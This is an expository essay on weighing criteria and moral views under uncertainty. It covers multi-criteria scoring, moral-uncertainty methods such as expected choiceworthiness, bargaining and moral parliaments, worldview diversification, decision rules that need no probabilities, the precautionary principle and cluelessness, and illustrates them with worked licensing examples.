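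Cues can also lose their validity once people know that a decision depends on them. A company that knows its licence depends on a single safety test has a strong incentive to build a product that passes that test and perhaps little else. It is harder to make an unsafe product pass several different tests. Todd and Gigerenzer expect important cues to stay important, as April keeps bringing showers, but the weather does not respond to forecasts as companies can respond to tests.

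Some parts of an unprecedented decision repeat. An agency that approves hundreds of AI products can record which pre-release tests predicted later faults, and after enough cases it may find that one test predicts them almost as well as all the tests together. It would then have evidence for using that test alone in routine approvals. The records would be much weaker evidence about a system far more capable than any it had approved.

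## How can many criteria and moral views be weighed together?

The Denver officials who could not agree on a bullet disagreed about values as well as facts. In prediction, past cases can be used to correct the weight on a cue, because the weight measures how well the cue forecasts an outcome, but a government can't use past cases to determine how much safety to give up for fairness. Someone has to decide that, and the available methods range from adding up weighted scores to putting safety ahead of everything else. Philosophers also have methods for handling disagreements about ethics itself, most of them similar to the ones officials already use.

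### Scores and swing weights

Multi-criteria decision analysis is the usual name for choosing by weighted criteria. The British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* sets out the steps. Analysts list the options, record how each performs on every criterion, and check whether any option is at least as good as another on all of them. They then score each option's performance and weight the criteria, leaving cost out of both steps. Finally, they add up the weighted scores and test how much the answer depends on the inputs.

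Suppose a government is choosing between two licensing schemes for a new technology. Scheme A admits a few large firms under very strict supervision, while Scheme B admits many firms under lighter supervision. The scores run from 0 to 100.

| | Safety | Benefit | Fairness | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Scheme A | 100 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Scheme B | 70 | 80 | 70 | 73 |

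Each score needs a scale. If a safety score of 0 means 100 serious accidents a year and a score of 100 means none, then on a straight-line scale Scheme B's score of 70 means 30 accidents. The scale can also be curved, since officials may care more about cutting accidents from 100 to 50 than from 50 to none. When a project needs high rigour, analysts work out such a curve for each criterion. In quicker projects, they ask people to rate the options.

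The weights come from "swing weighting", which the British guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* describes as the critical element. Officials imagine a scheme that scores 0 on every criterion and choose the one they would most like to raise to 100. They choose safety and give that swing 100 points. They judge that raising benefit from worst to best is worth 60 points, and raising fairness 40. Dividing each figure by the total of 200 gives the weights in the table. Officials only have to judge what it is worth to go from 100 accidents a year to none, not how important safety is in general.

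Scheme B wins by 73 to 60, and a sensitivity test shows how far the inputs can change before the result does. If the officials split the rest of the weight equally between benefit and fairness, Scheme A wins only if the weight on safety exceeds about 0.65. With the original weights, Scheme B would still win if its benefit score fell from 80 to 40, or if it caused 50 accidents a year instead of 30. People can therefore disagree substantially about the inputs and still choose the same scheme.

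Governments publish weights of this kind. The Scottish Government's *LHEES* guidance on local heat and energy efficiency strategies gives carbon emissions and fuel poverty 0.3 each and five other criteria 0.08 each. Neither of the two main criteria outweighs all the others combined, but together they outweigh the other five. A plan with full marks on both and zero on the rest would score 0.6, while a plan with the reverse marks would score 0.4.

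### Rules that limit trade-offs

A weighted sum is a compensatory rule, so Scheme B's benefits make up for 30 accidents a year that Scheme A would prevent. Someone who thinks benefits should not offset accidents has several alternatives to a weighted sum.

The most severe rule is lexicographic, with safety first. Scheme A wins by 100 to 70 on safety, and the other scores are ignored. It would still win if Scheme B scored 99 on safety and 100 on everything else, which few people would defend. An obvious repair is to treat differences under, say, 5 points as ties, but this can create a cycle in which every scheme loses to another. Suppose three schemes score 100, 96 and 92 on safety, and 10, 50 and 90 on benefit. The second ties with the first on safety and beats it on benefit, and the third beats the second in the same way. But the first beats the third on safety, because they differ by 8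 points.

A minimum threshold excludes any option that scores below a set level, whatever its other merits. If the government requires at least 80 on safety, only Scheme A qualifies. If it requires at least 30 on fairness, only Scheme B qualifies, and if it requires both, neither does. Thresholds work well when there is a reason for the minimum, such as a legal duty. They are harder to justify when 80 was chosen just because it is a round number, since a scheme that scores 79 is then excluded for missing it by one point. Many decision-makers screen options with thresholds, then add up weighted scores for those that remain.

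Outranking methods, which the French researcher Bernard Roy pioneered in the 1960s, compare options in pairs. In a typical version, one option outranks another if the criteria on which it does at least as well carry enough of the weight, and if it doesn't fall too far behind on any single criterion. Suppose the required weight is 0.6. Scheme A is ahead on safety, which has a weight of 0.5, and Scheme B is ahead on the other criteria, whose weights also add up to 0.5, so neither outranks the other. Lowering the weight on safety to 0.4 would give Scheme B the 0.6 it needs, but a veto on any option that trails by more than 25 points on safety would still block it. The size of a lead matters only if it triggers a veto, so a huge benefit can't make up for a serious accident record. The drawback is that the method sometimes gives no verdict, which may accurately reflect a hard choice but doesn't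 help a government that still has to license somebody.

### Double counting, ranges and rank reversal

A well-known problem with weighted sums is double counting. Suppose the officials add "reliability" as a fourth criterion with the same weight as safety, and it turns out to measure the same accidents. Safety now has two-thirds of the total weight, which is past the tipping point of 0.65, and Scheme A wins by about 73 to 72, even though nobody decided that safety should count for more. To guard against this, analysts ask whether an option could do well on one criterion and badly on another for reasons people care about. They ask this for each pair of criteria and merge the two if the answer is no. The check is less reliable when criteria overlap only in part, as fuel poverty and social effects may do in the Scottish list.

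People also tend to choose weights without thinking about the range of the scores. Suppose an analyst resets each scale so that the worst scheme on offer gets 0 and the best gets 100, but keeps the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Scheme A now has 100 on safety and 0 on the rest, and Scheme B has the reverse. They tie at 50, so Scheme B loses its lead although neither scheme has changed. The officials gave safety a weight of 0.5 when its scale covered a range of 100 accidents, but the scale now covers only 30. If they adjust the weights to match the new ranges, safety's falls to about 0.35, benefit's rises to 0.42 and fairness's to 0.23, and Scheme B wins again, by 65 to 35.

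Scales that depend on the options can also cause rank reversal, in which adding an option changes the order of the others. With the reset scales and weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20, Scheme A beats Scheme B by 55 to 45. Suppose someone then proposes Scheme C, which would score 0, 100 and 70 on the original scales. Scheme C is so unsafe that Scheme B's 30 accidents are no longer the worst case, and Scheme B's safety score rises from 0 to 70. Scheme B now scores about 77, Scheme A still scores 55, and Scheme C comes last with 45. A lobbyist for Scheme B could therefore make it win by proposing a very bad third option.

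Practitioners reply that fixing the ends of each scale in advance prevents this reversal, since a new option then can't affect the scores of the others. If an option falls outside the scale, they extend the scale and ask for the weights again. Some also defend a degree of reversal, because a scheme that was the only one to offer compensation to victims may reasonably seem less special once another does too. That is a fair point about preferences that depend on what is available, but it doesn't justify Scheme B's sudden success.

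### Following one moral theory

Officials may give criteria different weights because they hold different moral theories. One person can also be torn between theories, which philosophers call moral uncertainty. They describe it with credences, the probabilities the person gives to each theory being correct. Catholic theologians debated the problem in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, but philosophers then largely neglected it until the end of the twentieth. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, connect moral uncertainty with the question of which laws a state can justify to its citizens. A state might use the share of citizens who hold each view in place of one person's credences.

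*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares the main proposals using the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She enjoys pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. The example involves four moral views. Human Welfare counts only the welfare of people, Vertebrate Welfare also counts that of pigs, Animal Welfare adds clams, and No Pork forbids eating pork absolutely.

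| | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Linguine with clams | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Lentil curry | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |

Under the rule called "my favourite theory", Kira acts on the theory she finds most credible, so she orders the pork pie, even though she is 60 per cent sure that the theory is wrong. The rule ignores how much is at stake under each theory, so high stakes cannot let a less credible theory take over the decision. But the most credible theory alone determines the choice, which makes this the plainest form of the dominant-factor approach. *Metanormative Methods*, a guide from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, objects that someone barely more confident in one theory than in its rivals would act exactly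 as if she were certain.

The rule also depends on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord imagine a person who gives 90 per cent credence to utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise overall welfare, and 10 per cent to egoism. If her 90 per cent is spread evenly over ten versions of utilitarianism, each has 9 per cent and the rule selects egoism. Splitting a theory weakens it here, while listing safety twice gave safety more weight in the licensing case. Kira could avoid this problem by choosing the option most likely to be right, which is the linguine at 50 per cent, but she would still be ignoring how serious each mistake would be.

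### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

The best-known way to include the stakes is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. For each option, Kira multiplies how strongly each theory supports it by her credence in that theory, then adds up the results. This is the same as the licensing calculation, with theories as the criteria and credences as the weights.

Suppose that Human Welfare and Vertebrate Welfare both rank linguine above curry by 2 units because Kira would enjoy it more. No Pork ranks the two equally. Animal Welfare ranks the curry higher by a larger amount, D, because the linguine contains clams. Weighted by Kira's credences, the linguine gains 0.7 × 2, or 1.4, and the curry gains 0.1 × D, so the curry is the better choice if D exceeds 14. A theory with only 10 per cent of her credence can then determine the choice against two theories with 70 per cent between them. That seems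 reasonable, since the death of an animal that matters morally is far more serious than a slightly less enjoyable dinner.

It seems much less reasonable if her credence in Animal Welfare is 0.1 per cent. The curry then wins only if D is at least about 1,400, but the method puts no limit on D. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which killing any animal, even accidentally killing the smallest insect, is as bad as killing a person. The method could require someone to live by this theory even if she thinks it almost certainly false. This is fanaticism again, except that an unlikely moral theory dominates the decision instead of an unlikely outcome. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) describe this as a weakness that undermines the whole proposal.

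Ordinary theories can cause this problem too. In *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (2025), Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, points out that any theory has an amplified version that gives the same advice but multiplies the stakes. In his example, the original theory has 10 per cent credence, and a version with 100,000 times the stakes has 0.1 per cent. The amplified version then has 1,000 times as much influence as the original. To avoid this, a person would have to be almost certain that every amplified version is false.

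A deeper problem is that moral theories have no common unit. Nobody knows how to compare the wrongness of eating pork, under a theory that forbids it absolutely, with a small loss of pleasure, under a theory that adds up welfare. One proposal is to rescale the theories so that each has the same variance, a measure of how widely its scores spread across the options. This limits how far a theory can dominate by using larger numbers, because a twin theory with every score multiplied by 100,000 is rescaled to match the original. But the spread depends on which options are listed, so adding an option can change the order of the old ones, as Scheme C did. Officials can avoid this in the licensing case by fixing the scale in advance, since they know what an accident is. It's much less clear what the ends of a fixed scale of wrongness would be.

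### Bargaining between theories

Other philosophers have tried to limit how much one theory can dominate the decision by imagining that each theory has an agent who negotiates for it. They usually use the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the option with the greatest product of the agents' gains. Each agent's gain is measured against what she would get if the talks failed.

Suppose Kira's friend divides her credence evenly between two theories and has three options. The first option gains 9 under one theory and 1 under the other, the second gains 1 and 9, and a compromise gains 4.5 under both. Expected choiceworthiness gives the extremes 5 each and the compromise 4.5, so she picks an extreme. Bargaining favours the option with the largest product of gains. The products are 9, 9 and 20.25, so it leads to the compromise. If every figure for one theory is multiplied by 1,000, expected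 choiceworthiness favours that theory's preferred option. Under bargaining, every product becomes 1,000 times larger and the compromise still wins, so exaggerating a theory's stakes doesn't let it control the decision. Credence still counts, because the usual formula raises each gain to the power of the theory's credence. With credences of 90 and 10 per cent, the first theory's preferred option would win, scoring about 7.2 against 4.5 for the compromise.

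A supporter of expected choiceworthiness can object that the compromise is worse, since it scores 4.5 on both theories while either extreme averages 5. Choosing it then looks too cautious. This objection is strong if the two theories share a unit, but otherwise the average of 5 means very little.

The results also depend on what happens if the talks fail. If the first theory's agent would get 4 anyway, her gain from the compromise is only 0.5, and her favorite option now wins by 5 to 2.25. A real committee's rules may specify the fallback, but there is no fact about what would happen if one person's moral theories failed to agree, so that person has to choose a fallback because it gives sensible results. Another weakness is that when there are only two options, bargaining doesn't account for the choice being trivial according to one theory and grave according to the other.

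Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked out the bargaining approach in detail, have become slightly more favourable to it. In the 2019 version of their paper, *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, they found bargaining somewhat less prone to fanaticism but tentatively preferred expected choiceworthiness. In the published version (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024), they compared bargaining with expected choiceworthiness using rescaled theories. They found that both approaches did much of what they had hoped, and they left open which was better.

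### A parliament of theories

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. He called it a metaphor and doubted that it was exactly correct. In Newberry and Ord's more detailed version, the delegates can make deals and propose compromises before they vote, and they believe that a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even a large majority then has a reason to satisfy a small minority, because the minority's option might win. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so that the parliament doesn't adopt something almost everyone opposes. Real politicians would figure this out, but the delegates are imaginary, so we can assume they keep believing in the lottery.

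Kira's parliament has 40 delegates for Human Welfare, 30 for Vertebrate Welfare, 10 for Animal Welfare and 20 for No Pork. Three of the groups strongly oppose the pork pie, Animal Welfare strongly opposes the clams, and no group strongly opposes the curry. Newberry and Ord judge that the delegates would most plausibly settle on the curry. Maximising expected choiceworthiness also selects the curry, but it requires a numerical value for D.

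A theory with high stakes can't take over this parliament, because high stakes don't earn it extra seats. Its delegates can concentrate their influence on the votes that matter most to them and give way on others, but they gain nothing by treating every vote as vital. How much they get still depends on how stubbornly they negotiate. Davis asks whether a theory that demands everything is more like a tough coalition partner or a terrorist, whom most parliaments would exclude, and he doubts that there is good evidence either way.

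The parliament has a serious flaw of its own. Suppose three theories have a third of the seats each and rank the government's options for a new technology as follows:

- Permit, then stage, then wait.
- Stage, then wait, then permit.
- Wait, then permit, then stage.

Two-thirds of the delegates prefer permitting to staging, two-thirds prefer staging to waiting, and two-thirds prefer waiting to permitting. If the government takes the options in pairs, the result depends on which pair it votes on first. A series of separate votes can also produce an outcome that is worse by every theory's standards than another series would have produced, because delegates can't make a concession on an early vote in return for one on a later vote. Bundling all the decisions into one vote removes the problem, but nobody could work out its result.

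The moral parliament escapes fanaticism by allowing cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Newberry and Ord think this may be nearly unavoidable for any approach that escapes fanaticism. The dying woman offered the devil's tickets faced the same set of options, and cyclic preferences were one of them.

### Worldview diversification

If the resource is money, it can be divided among moral theories without a vote. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) describes a version of internal bargaining in which each theory's agent controls a share of a person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. In an example from the Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a donor torn between global health and the long-term future might give 60 per cent of her donations to global health, and presumably the rest to the future. No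 agent can spend more than its share, so a theory can't take over, however high the stakes are according to that theory. But many decisions can't be divided this way. A government must either permit a technology or not, although approval in stages may sometimes serve as a compromise.

Karnofsky adopted a looser version at Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016) explains in *Worldview Diversification* that the funder would put substantial resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible. A worldview here is a set of debatable moral and factual beliefs that favours one kind of giving. He begins with the case against spreading resources this way. A leading malaria charity could save a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns against battery cages could spare 200 hens for every dollar. If each hen has two years that are 25 per cent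 better, the campaigns do the equivalent of adding one year of hen life for every cent spent. Per dollar, that is 10,000 times as much good as the malaria charity does if hens count as much as people, 100 times as much if people count 100 times more, and none if hens don't count at all. The two causes would be about equally good only if the moral weight of a hen happened to fall in a narrow range, which is a reason to pick the best guess and put everything behind it.

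His reply relies on diminishing returns. He guesses that giving ten times as much to one of these causes achieves only about twice as much. Suppose one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, and a tenth of the budget achieves 1 unit under any of the other nine. Putting the whole budget behind the best worldview achieves 10 units. Spreading it evenly achieves 5 units from the best and 9 from the rest, or 14 in total, so even a funder who cares only about expected value does better by diversifying.

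This argument fails if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others, because doubling its output then outweighs everything the others would have done. Karnofsky accepts that differences of orders of magnitude would defeat it, but his own example has differences that large. Even with a 10 per cent chance that hens count at a hundredth of a person's value, and a 90 per cent chance that they don't count at all, the campaigns would be ten times as good on average. Karnofsky's judgment about expected value, rather than diminishing returns, therefore prevents a worldview with enormous stakes from dominating the decision. He judges that all the plausible worldviews have roughly similar expected value once he allows for doubts about the calculation itself, and he links this judgment to cluster thinking.

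He also argues from fairness, which needs no common unit. Suppose people with different values had to agree on how to use their money before knowing who would be rich. They might agree that whoever became very rich would fund everyone's most important causes up to the point of diminishing returns. On his figures, the rich person would achieve half as much by her own values as she could have, while each of the others would gain a great deal. The agreement gives every worldview a claim to some of the money, but doesn't specify how much. Karnofsky's approach in 2016 was to fund each cause until returns fell off sharply or money would clearly do more elsewhere, and he admitted that he had no detailed framework. *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018) proposed dividing the money into buckets, taking account of the credence in each worldview, the total value at stake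 and possible fairness agreements. If the value at stake gets enough weight, a worldview with very high stakes could still take most of the money.

Diversification has practical advantages as well. A funder with staff in several fields can change direction if it changes its mind, and it learns from the causes that give quick results. Karnofsky recommends diversifying to large funders but not to someone giving $100,000 a year, who is unlikely to run into diminishing returns.

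### Changing the aggregation rule

Rethink Priorities' online Moral Parliament Tool lets people enter their credences in various worldviews and see how different rules would divide a budget between charitable projects. Davis tested it on three projects each from global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes, using equal credence in every worldview as well as several other distributions. With the same credences, any one of the three causes could receive at least 75 per cent of the budget, and sometimes nearly all of it, depending on the rule. He concludes that the choice of rule may matter more than the choice of moral theory, especially for people with little confidence in any one theory.

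Some of these differences follow from how the rules work. The tool assumes by default that the value of a project grows with the square root of its funding. On that assumption, someone who values one project three times as highly as another should split her money nine to one between them, and someone who values it ten times as highly should give it 99 per cent. Diminishing returns of this strength produce some diversification, but very little under a worldview in which the stakes differ tenfold.

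Under approval voting, each delegate approves any budget that is at least 80 per cent as good as her ideal one, and the budget with the most approvals wins. The strength of delegates' preferences hardly matters, so a minority with extreme views can't easily take over the decision, but an option that many delegates strongly prefer can lose. If half the delegates find one option just acceptable and only 45 per cent approve another, which they think is by far the best, the first option wins. Judging each option by its lowest score on any worldview looks more cautious, but it doesn't prevent takeover, because an option can be vetoed for being horrific according to a worldview with almost no credence.

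Davis also found that adding a single project, on cruel methods of pest control, changed the results radically under the Borda rule. For each worldview, this rule scores a project by the number of projects ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, then adds up the scores weighted by credence. Suppose one worldview has 60 per cent credence and prefers project A to project B, while another has 40 per cent and prefers B to A. A wins. Now suppose project C is added, and the first worldview ranks it last while the second ranks it between B and A. A's score is then 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2, or 0.4, and B's is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 2, or 0.8, so B wins, even though C itself scores lowest of the three.

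Davis takes these results as a reason to distrust anyone who is confident that one cause is best. He notes that philosophers began studying the choice between rules systematically only around 2000, and he considers a persuasive philosophical argument for any rule weaker evidence than a single randomised trial. He tentatively favours spreading resources. That is also a rule for handling uncertainty, and people who prefer expected choiceworthiness would say it needs an argument as much as their own rule does.

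Rethink Priorities (2026) has since used similar methods to divide donations between charitable funds. Its Cross-Cause Fund, launched in May 2026, uses a model that can combine worldviews in up to nine ways. Replying to a commenter on the announcement, staff confirmed that placing any weight meaningfully above zero on effects more than 500 years away gives the funds for preventing catastrophes a very large score, because nearly all the expected benefit lies in the distant future. They added that the fund uses 14 worldviews, some of which give the far future no weight, and that diversifying between them limits the effect. Having many worldviews would not be enough without diversification. If the model simply averaged the raw scores, a single worldview that gave weight to the far future would outweigh the other 13.

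## What should decide when no probability can be defended?

Calculating expected value requires probabilities, and most methods for handling moral uncertainty require credences. A government that can defend neither can still use rules that depend only on the payoffs. Officials then don't have to argue about probabilities, but different rules often lead to different choices, and each relies on an assumption that may be as hard to defend as a probability.

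### Four rules that need no odds

Take again the government that can permit a technology, approve it in stages or wait. Depending on whether the technology proves harmless, correctable or catastrophic, permitting yields 100, 20 or −100, staging yields 70, 40 or −20, and waiting yields 10, 10 or 5. Four classical rules turn these payoffs into a choice:

- Maximin, which the mathematician Abraham Wald developed, compares the worst payoffs of the options and picks the option whose worst payoff is highest.
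- Equal odds treats all the states as equally likely and picks the option with the highest average.
- Minimax regret, from the statistician Leonard Savage, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.
- Hurwicz's rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, averages each option's best and worst payoffs, with a weight that reflects how optimistic the decision-maker is.

Regret is the gap between what an option yields in a state and what the best option would have yielded there. Staging has a regret of 30 if the technology is harmless, because permitting would have yielded 100. It has no regret in the correctable state, because it is the best option there. In the catastrophic state it has a regret of 25, because waiting would have yielded 5. Its largest regret is therefore 30.

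| Option | Worst payoff | Average at equal odds | Largest regret | Hurwicz score with 0.9 on the best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit now | −100 | 6.7 | 105 | 80 |
| Approve in stages | −20 | 30 | 30 | 61 |
| Wait | 5 | 8.3 | 90 | 9.5 |

Maximin picks waiting, equal odds and minimax regret pick staging, and Hurwicz's rule picks permitting.

Staging wins under two of the rules only because it keeps most of the benefit and avoids most of the harm, so a middle course is not always the right choice when nobody knows the odds. Suppose staged approval is slow and its checks catch very little, so that it yields 20, 15 or −90. Its average falls to about −18, and waiting is now the best option under equal odds. Waiting is also best under minimax regret, since its largest regret is 90, compared with 95 for staging and 105 for permitting. No odds would make this version of staging the best option,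 because a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of permitting and a 40 per cent chance of waiting does better in every state, yielding 64, 16 or −58 on average.

### What the rules assume

Following maximin can mean giving up a great deal for a tiny improvement in the worst case. If good safeguards raised staging's payoff in a catastrophe from −20 to 4, a government following maximin would still wait, because waiting's worst payoff is 5. It would give up 60 units if the technology were harmless, and 30 if it were correctable, to gain one unit in a catastrophe.

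Hurwicz's rule avoids this, but someone has to choose the weight. With the original payoffs, waiting wins if the weight on the best case is below about 0.29, permitting wins if it is above about 0.73, and staging wins in between. Every option here has its best outcome if the technology is harmless and its worst if it is catastrophic, so a weight of 0.9 has the same effect as a 90 per cent chance that the technology is harmless and a 10 per cent chance that it is catastrophic. Officials who can't defend those odds will have the same trouble defending the weight.

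Minimax regret depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone proposes an emergency programme of defences that would yield −50 if the technology is harmless, 0 if it is correctable and 80 if it is catastrophic. The programme has a largest regret of 150, so the government rejects it. But the programme is now the best option in a catastrophe, where staging would yield 100 less, so staging's largest regret rises from 30 to 100. Waiting still has a largest regret of 90, so the government now chooses it over staging. The same kind of rank reversal can occur with weighted scores, but here fixing the ends of the scale would not prevent it.

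Assigning equal odds gives different results depending on how people divide up the possibilities. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of someone about to take a book of unknown colour from a shelf. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the chance of red is one half, but if they are ten colours, it is one tenth. The government's decision can change in the same way. If it divides the harmless state into four equally likely kinds of harmless technology, permitting beats staging by 53 to 50. If it divides the catastrophic state into four kinds of catastrophe instead, waiting beats staging by 6.7 to 5.

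Greaves leaves open that equal odds are sometimes right. Someone who knows only that a coin has two sides should surely give heads a chance of one half. But nobody has a general test for when possibilities are similar enough to be given equal odds, and there is little reason to think that "harmless" and "catastrophic" are.

### The precautionary principle

Governments have their own rule for serious threats with unknown odds, the precautionary principle. Under the version they adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This version rules out only one excuse for inaction, and few people object to it. Stronger versions require precautions whenever an activity might plausibly cause serious harm, or forbid the activity until its supporters show it is safe. These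 versions give one factor priority, because the activity's benefits no longer count once the possible harm is serious enough.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong principle is paralysing, because precautions carry risks too. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs but leaves other patients without treatment. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Applied consistently, the principle would forbid both an activity and the precautions against it. Sunstein thinks it seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks, especially new and vivid ones, and overlook others. Waiting may look safe in the government's table, where its payoff never falls below 5, only because nobody asked what could go wrong during the delay.

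This objection is strong against a principle that forbids every risk of harm, but weaker against one that applies only to catastrophes. Sunstein himself accepted a narrower principle for catastrophic risks whose probabilities are unknown.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrow version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He treats it as maximin and, drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, limits its use to cases that meet four conditions:

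- Decision-makers have no reliable information about the probabilities.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees.
- The other options could have results that they find unacceptable.
- The threats they are considering are realistic.

In the original example, the government has no reliable odds, but waiting guarantees only 5. Officials may care a good deal about the chance of 70 or 100 and find staging's worst result of −20 acceptable. If so, Gardiner's conditions fail, and there is no special reason to use maximin. The case for maximin is stronger if staging could lose 90 and the country is prosperous enough to do without the technology.

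These conditions rule out most of the absurd uses of maximin. But officials can't separate realistic threats from fanciful ones without at least a rough judgment of how likely they are, so even this version still relies partly on probabilities.

Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) answers Sunstein by requiring proportionality, which means that precautions should match how plausible and how severe the threat is. Proportionality has two parts. Consistency requires that the principle not condemn the precaution it recommends, and efficiency favours whichever consistent precaution gives up the least. Under a ban on any option that could lose more than 50, waiting and the original version of staging both pass the consistency test. Efficiency then favours staging, which gives up only 30 if the technology is harmless, while waiting gives up 90.

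Steel's reply shows that a precautionary principle need not forbid everything, but someone still has to decide how much harm and how much evidence should trigger it. Suppose that staging could lose 90, and that waiting could lose 80 because a careless rival might build the technology first. A limit of 50 now forbids all three options, so officials have to adjust it. A limit of 85 allows only waiting, while a limit of 95 also allows staging, which loses less if all goes well. Officials who can't say why the limit should be 85 rather than 95 have no principled way to choose between the two policies.

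### A range of odds in place of one number

People who can't defend a single probability may still know something about the odds. Officials might agree that the chance of catastrophe is between 5 and 30 per cent but be unable to narrow it further. Imprecise probabilities represent this state of mind by a set of probability functions, each a complete assignment of odds. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) argue for using a set because picking one number from the range would be arbitrary, and because a set more faithfully represents evidence that is compatible with many assignments of odds.

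*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) illustrates the idea with two urns. A player knows that a ball from the first urn has a 50 per cent chance of being red, but does not know the chance for the second. Many people would pay more for a bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability can explain this, because anyone who thinks the chance of red in the second urn is below 50 per cent should think the chance of the other colour is above it. A set of probabilities can explain it if the player judges each bet by its lowest expected value. Suppose she thinks the chance of red in the second urn could be anything from 30 to 70 per cent. A bet on either colour that pays 100 is then worth 30 to her with the second urn and 50 with the first.

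The same method can narrow the government's choice, for example when the probability of the correctable state is fixed at 30 per cent and the chance of catastrophe varies between 5 and 30 per cent.

| Option | Expected value at 5 per cent | Expected value at 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Permit now | 66 | 16 |
| Approve in stages | 56.5 | 34 |
| Wait | 9.75 | 8.5 |

Waiting is worse than the other two options throughout the range, so officials can reject it without agreeing on the odds. Permitting is better than staging at one end of the range and worse at the other. If officials judge the options by their lowest expected value, they will choose staging, whose expected value never falls below 34. The wider the range, the more cautious this method becomes. If officials allowed every possible assignment of odds, each option's lowest expected value would be its worst payoff, and the method would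 be the same as maximin.

Officials could also leave permitting and staging unranked. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) uses the maximality rule, under which an option is permissible unless another option has a higher expected value on every probability function in the set. Permitting and staging are then both permissible. This is different from a tie, because slightly improving one of two equal options would make it the better choice, but adding 1 to all of staging's payoffs would still leave it unranked against permitting.

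The maximality rule does not require a preference that the evidence cannot support, but it can accept too many options. Staging with payoffs of 20, 15 and −90 is not the best option under any odds. Yet if officials allowed every assignment of odds, the rule would accept it, because neither waiting nor permitting is better under all of them. Staging beats waiting if the technology is certainly harmless, and it beats permitting if the technology is certainly catastrophic. Mogensen also discusses a stricter rule, which requires an option to be best on at least one probability function and would therefore exclude this scheme.

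A series of choices between unranked options can also leave people worse off. Suppose the government has adopted staging in its original form. It is allowed to switch to permitting, because the two are unranked. It is then allowed to switch to a more bureaucratic staging scheme that yields 1 less than the original in every state, because this scheme and permitting are also unranked. If it makes both switches, it ends up with a scheme that is certainly worse than the one it had. Kollin and colleagues favour wise choice, an answer from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz that applies the test to whole plans. Under wise choice, the government should never adopt the plan of switching twice, because it is worse than the plan of keeping the original scheme.

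The ends of the range can look as arbitrary as a single number, since few people could explain why it should start at 5 per cent rather than 4. That hardly matters here, because permitting and staging are unranked for any range that includes values on both sides of about 14 per cent. It would matter a good deal if one end were close to 14 per cent.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Some effects are so hard to foresee that giving even a range of odds may seem overconfident. Greaves begins with someone who pauses to help an old lady across the road. The delay slightly changes when they and the people around them get home, and therefore which children some of those people conceive. Each of those children then affects others, and these effects continue for the rest of history without fading.

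The countless random consequences of an act don't reliably cancel out. Someone who takes 10,000 equal steps along a line, each in a random direction, typically ends up about 100 steps from where she started, and after a million steps she is about 1,000 away. The total effect of these consequences is therefore likely to be far larger than the good of helping one person across the road, and nobody can tell whether it is good or bad.

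Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which failing to help her does. These possibilities cancel out in the expected value even though the actual effects do not, so only the foreseeable benefit remains.

The philosopher James Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on equal odds and has the same problem as the colours on the bookshelf. Greaves replies that some restricted version of the principle must be right, even if nobody has worked out exactly how to state it. Medical statistics often start from a similar assumption, and someone who rejected it entirely would have no reason to believe what her doctor says about a test result. Greaves's reply seems good when the stories are mirror images.

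In complex cluelessness, there are reasons to think that one action would have systematically better long-run effects and different kinds of reasons to think the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives may increase the population, which may be good or bad, and it may also affect birth rates. Foreign funding for health services may weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own. The arguments that the world has too many people are not symmetrical with the arguments that it has too few, so there is no obvious way to apply equal odds.

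Bostrom's series of arguments about nanotechnology has the same structure. The reasons to think faster development would leave less time to prepare are quite different from the reasons to think it would put responsible people in charge.

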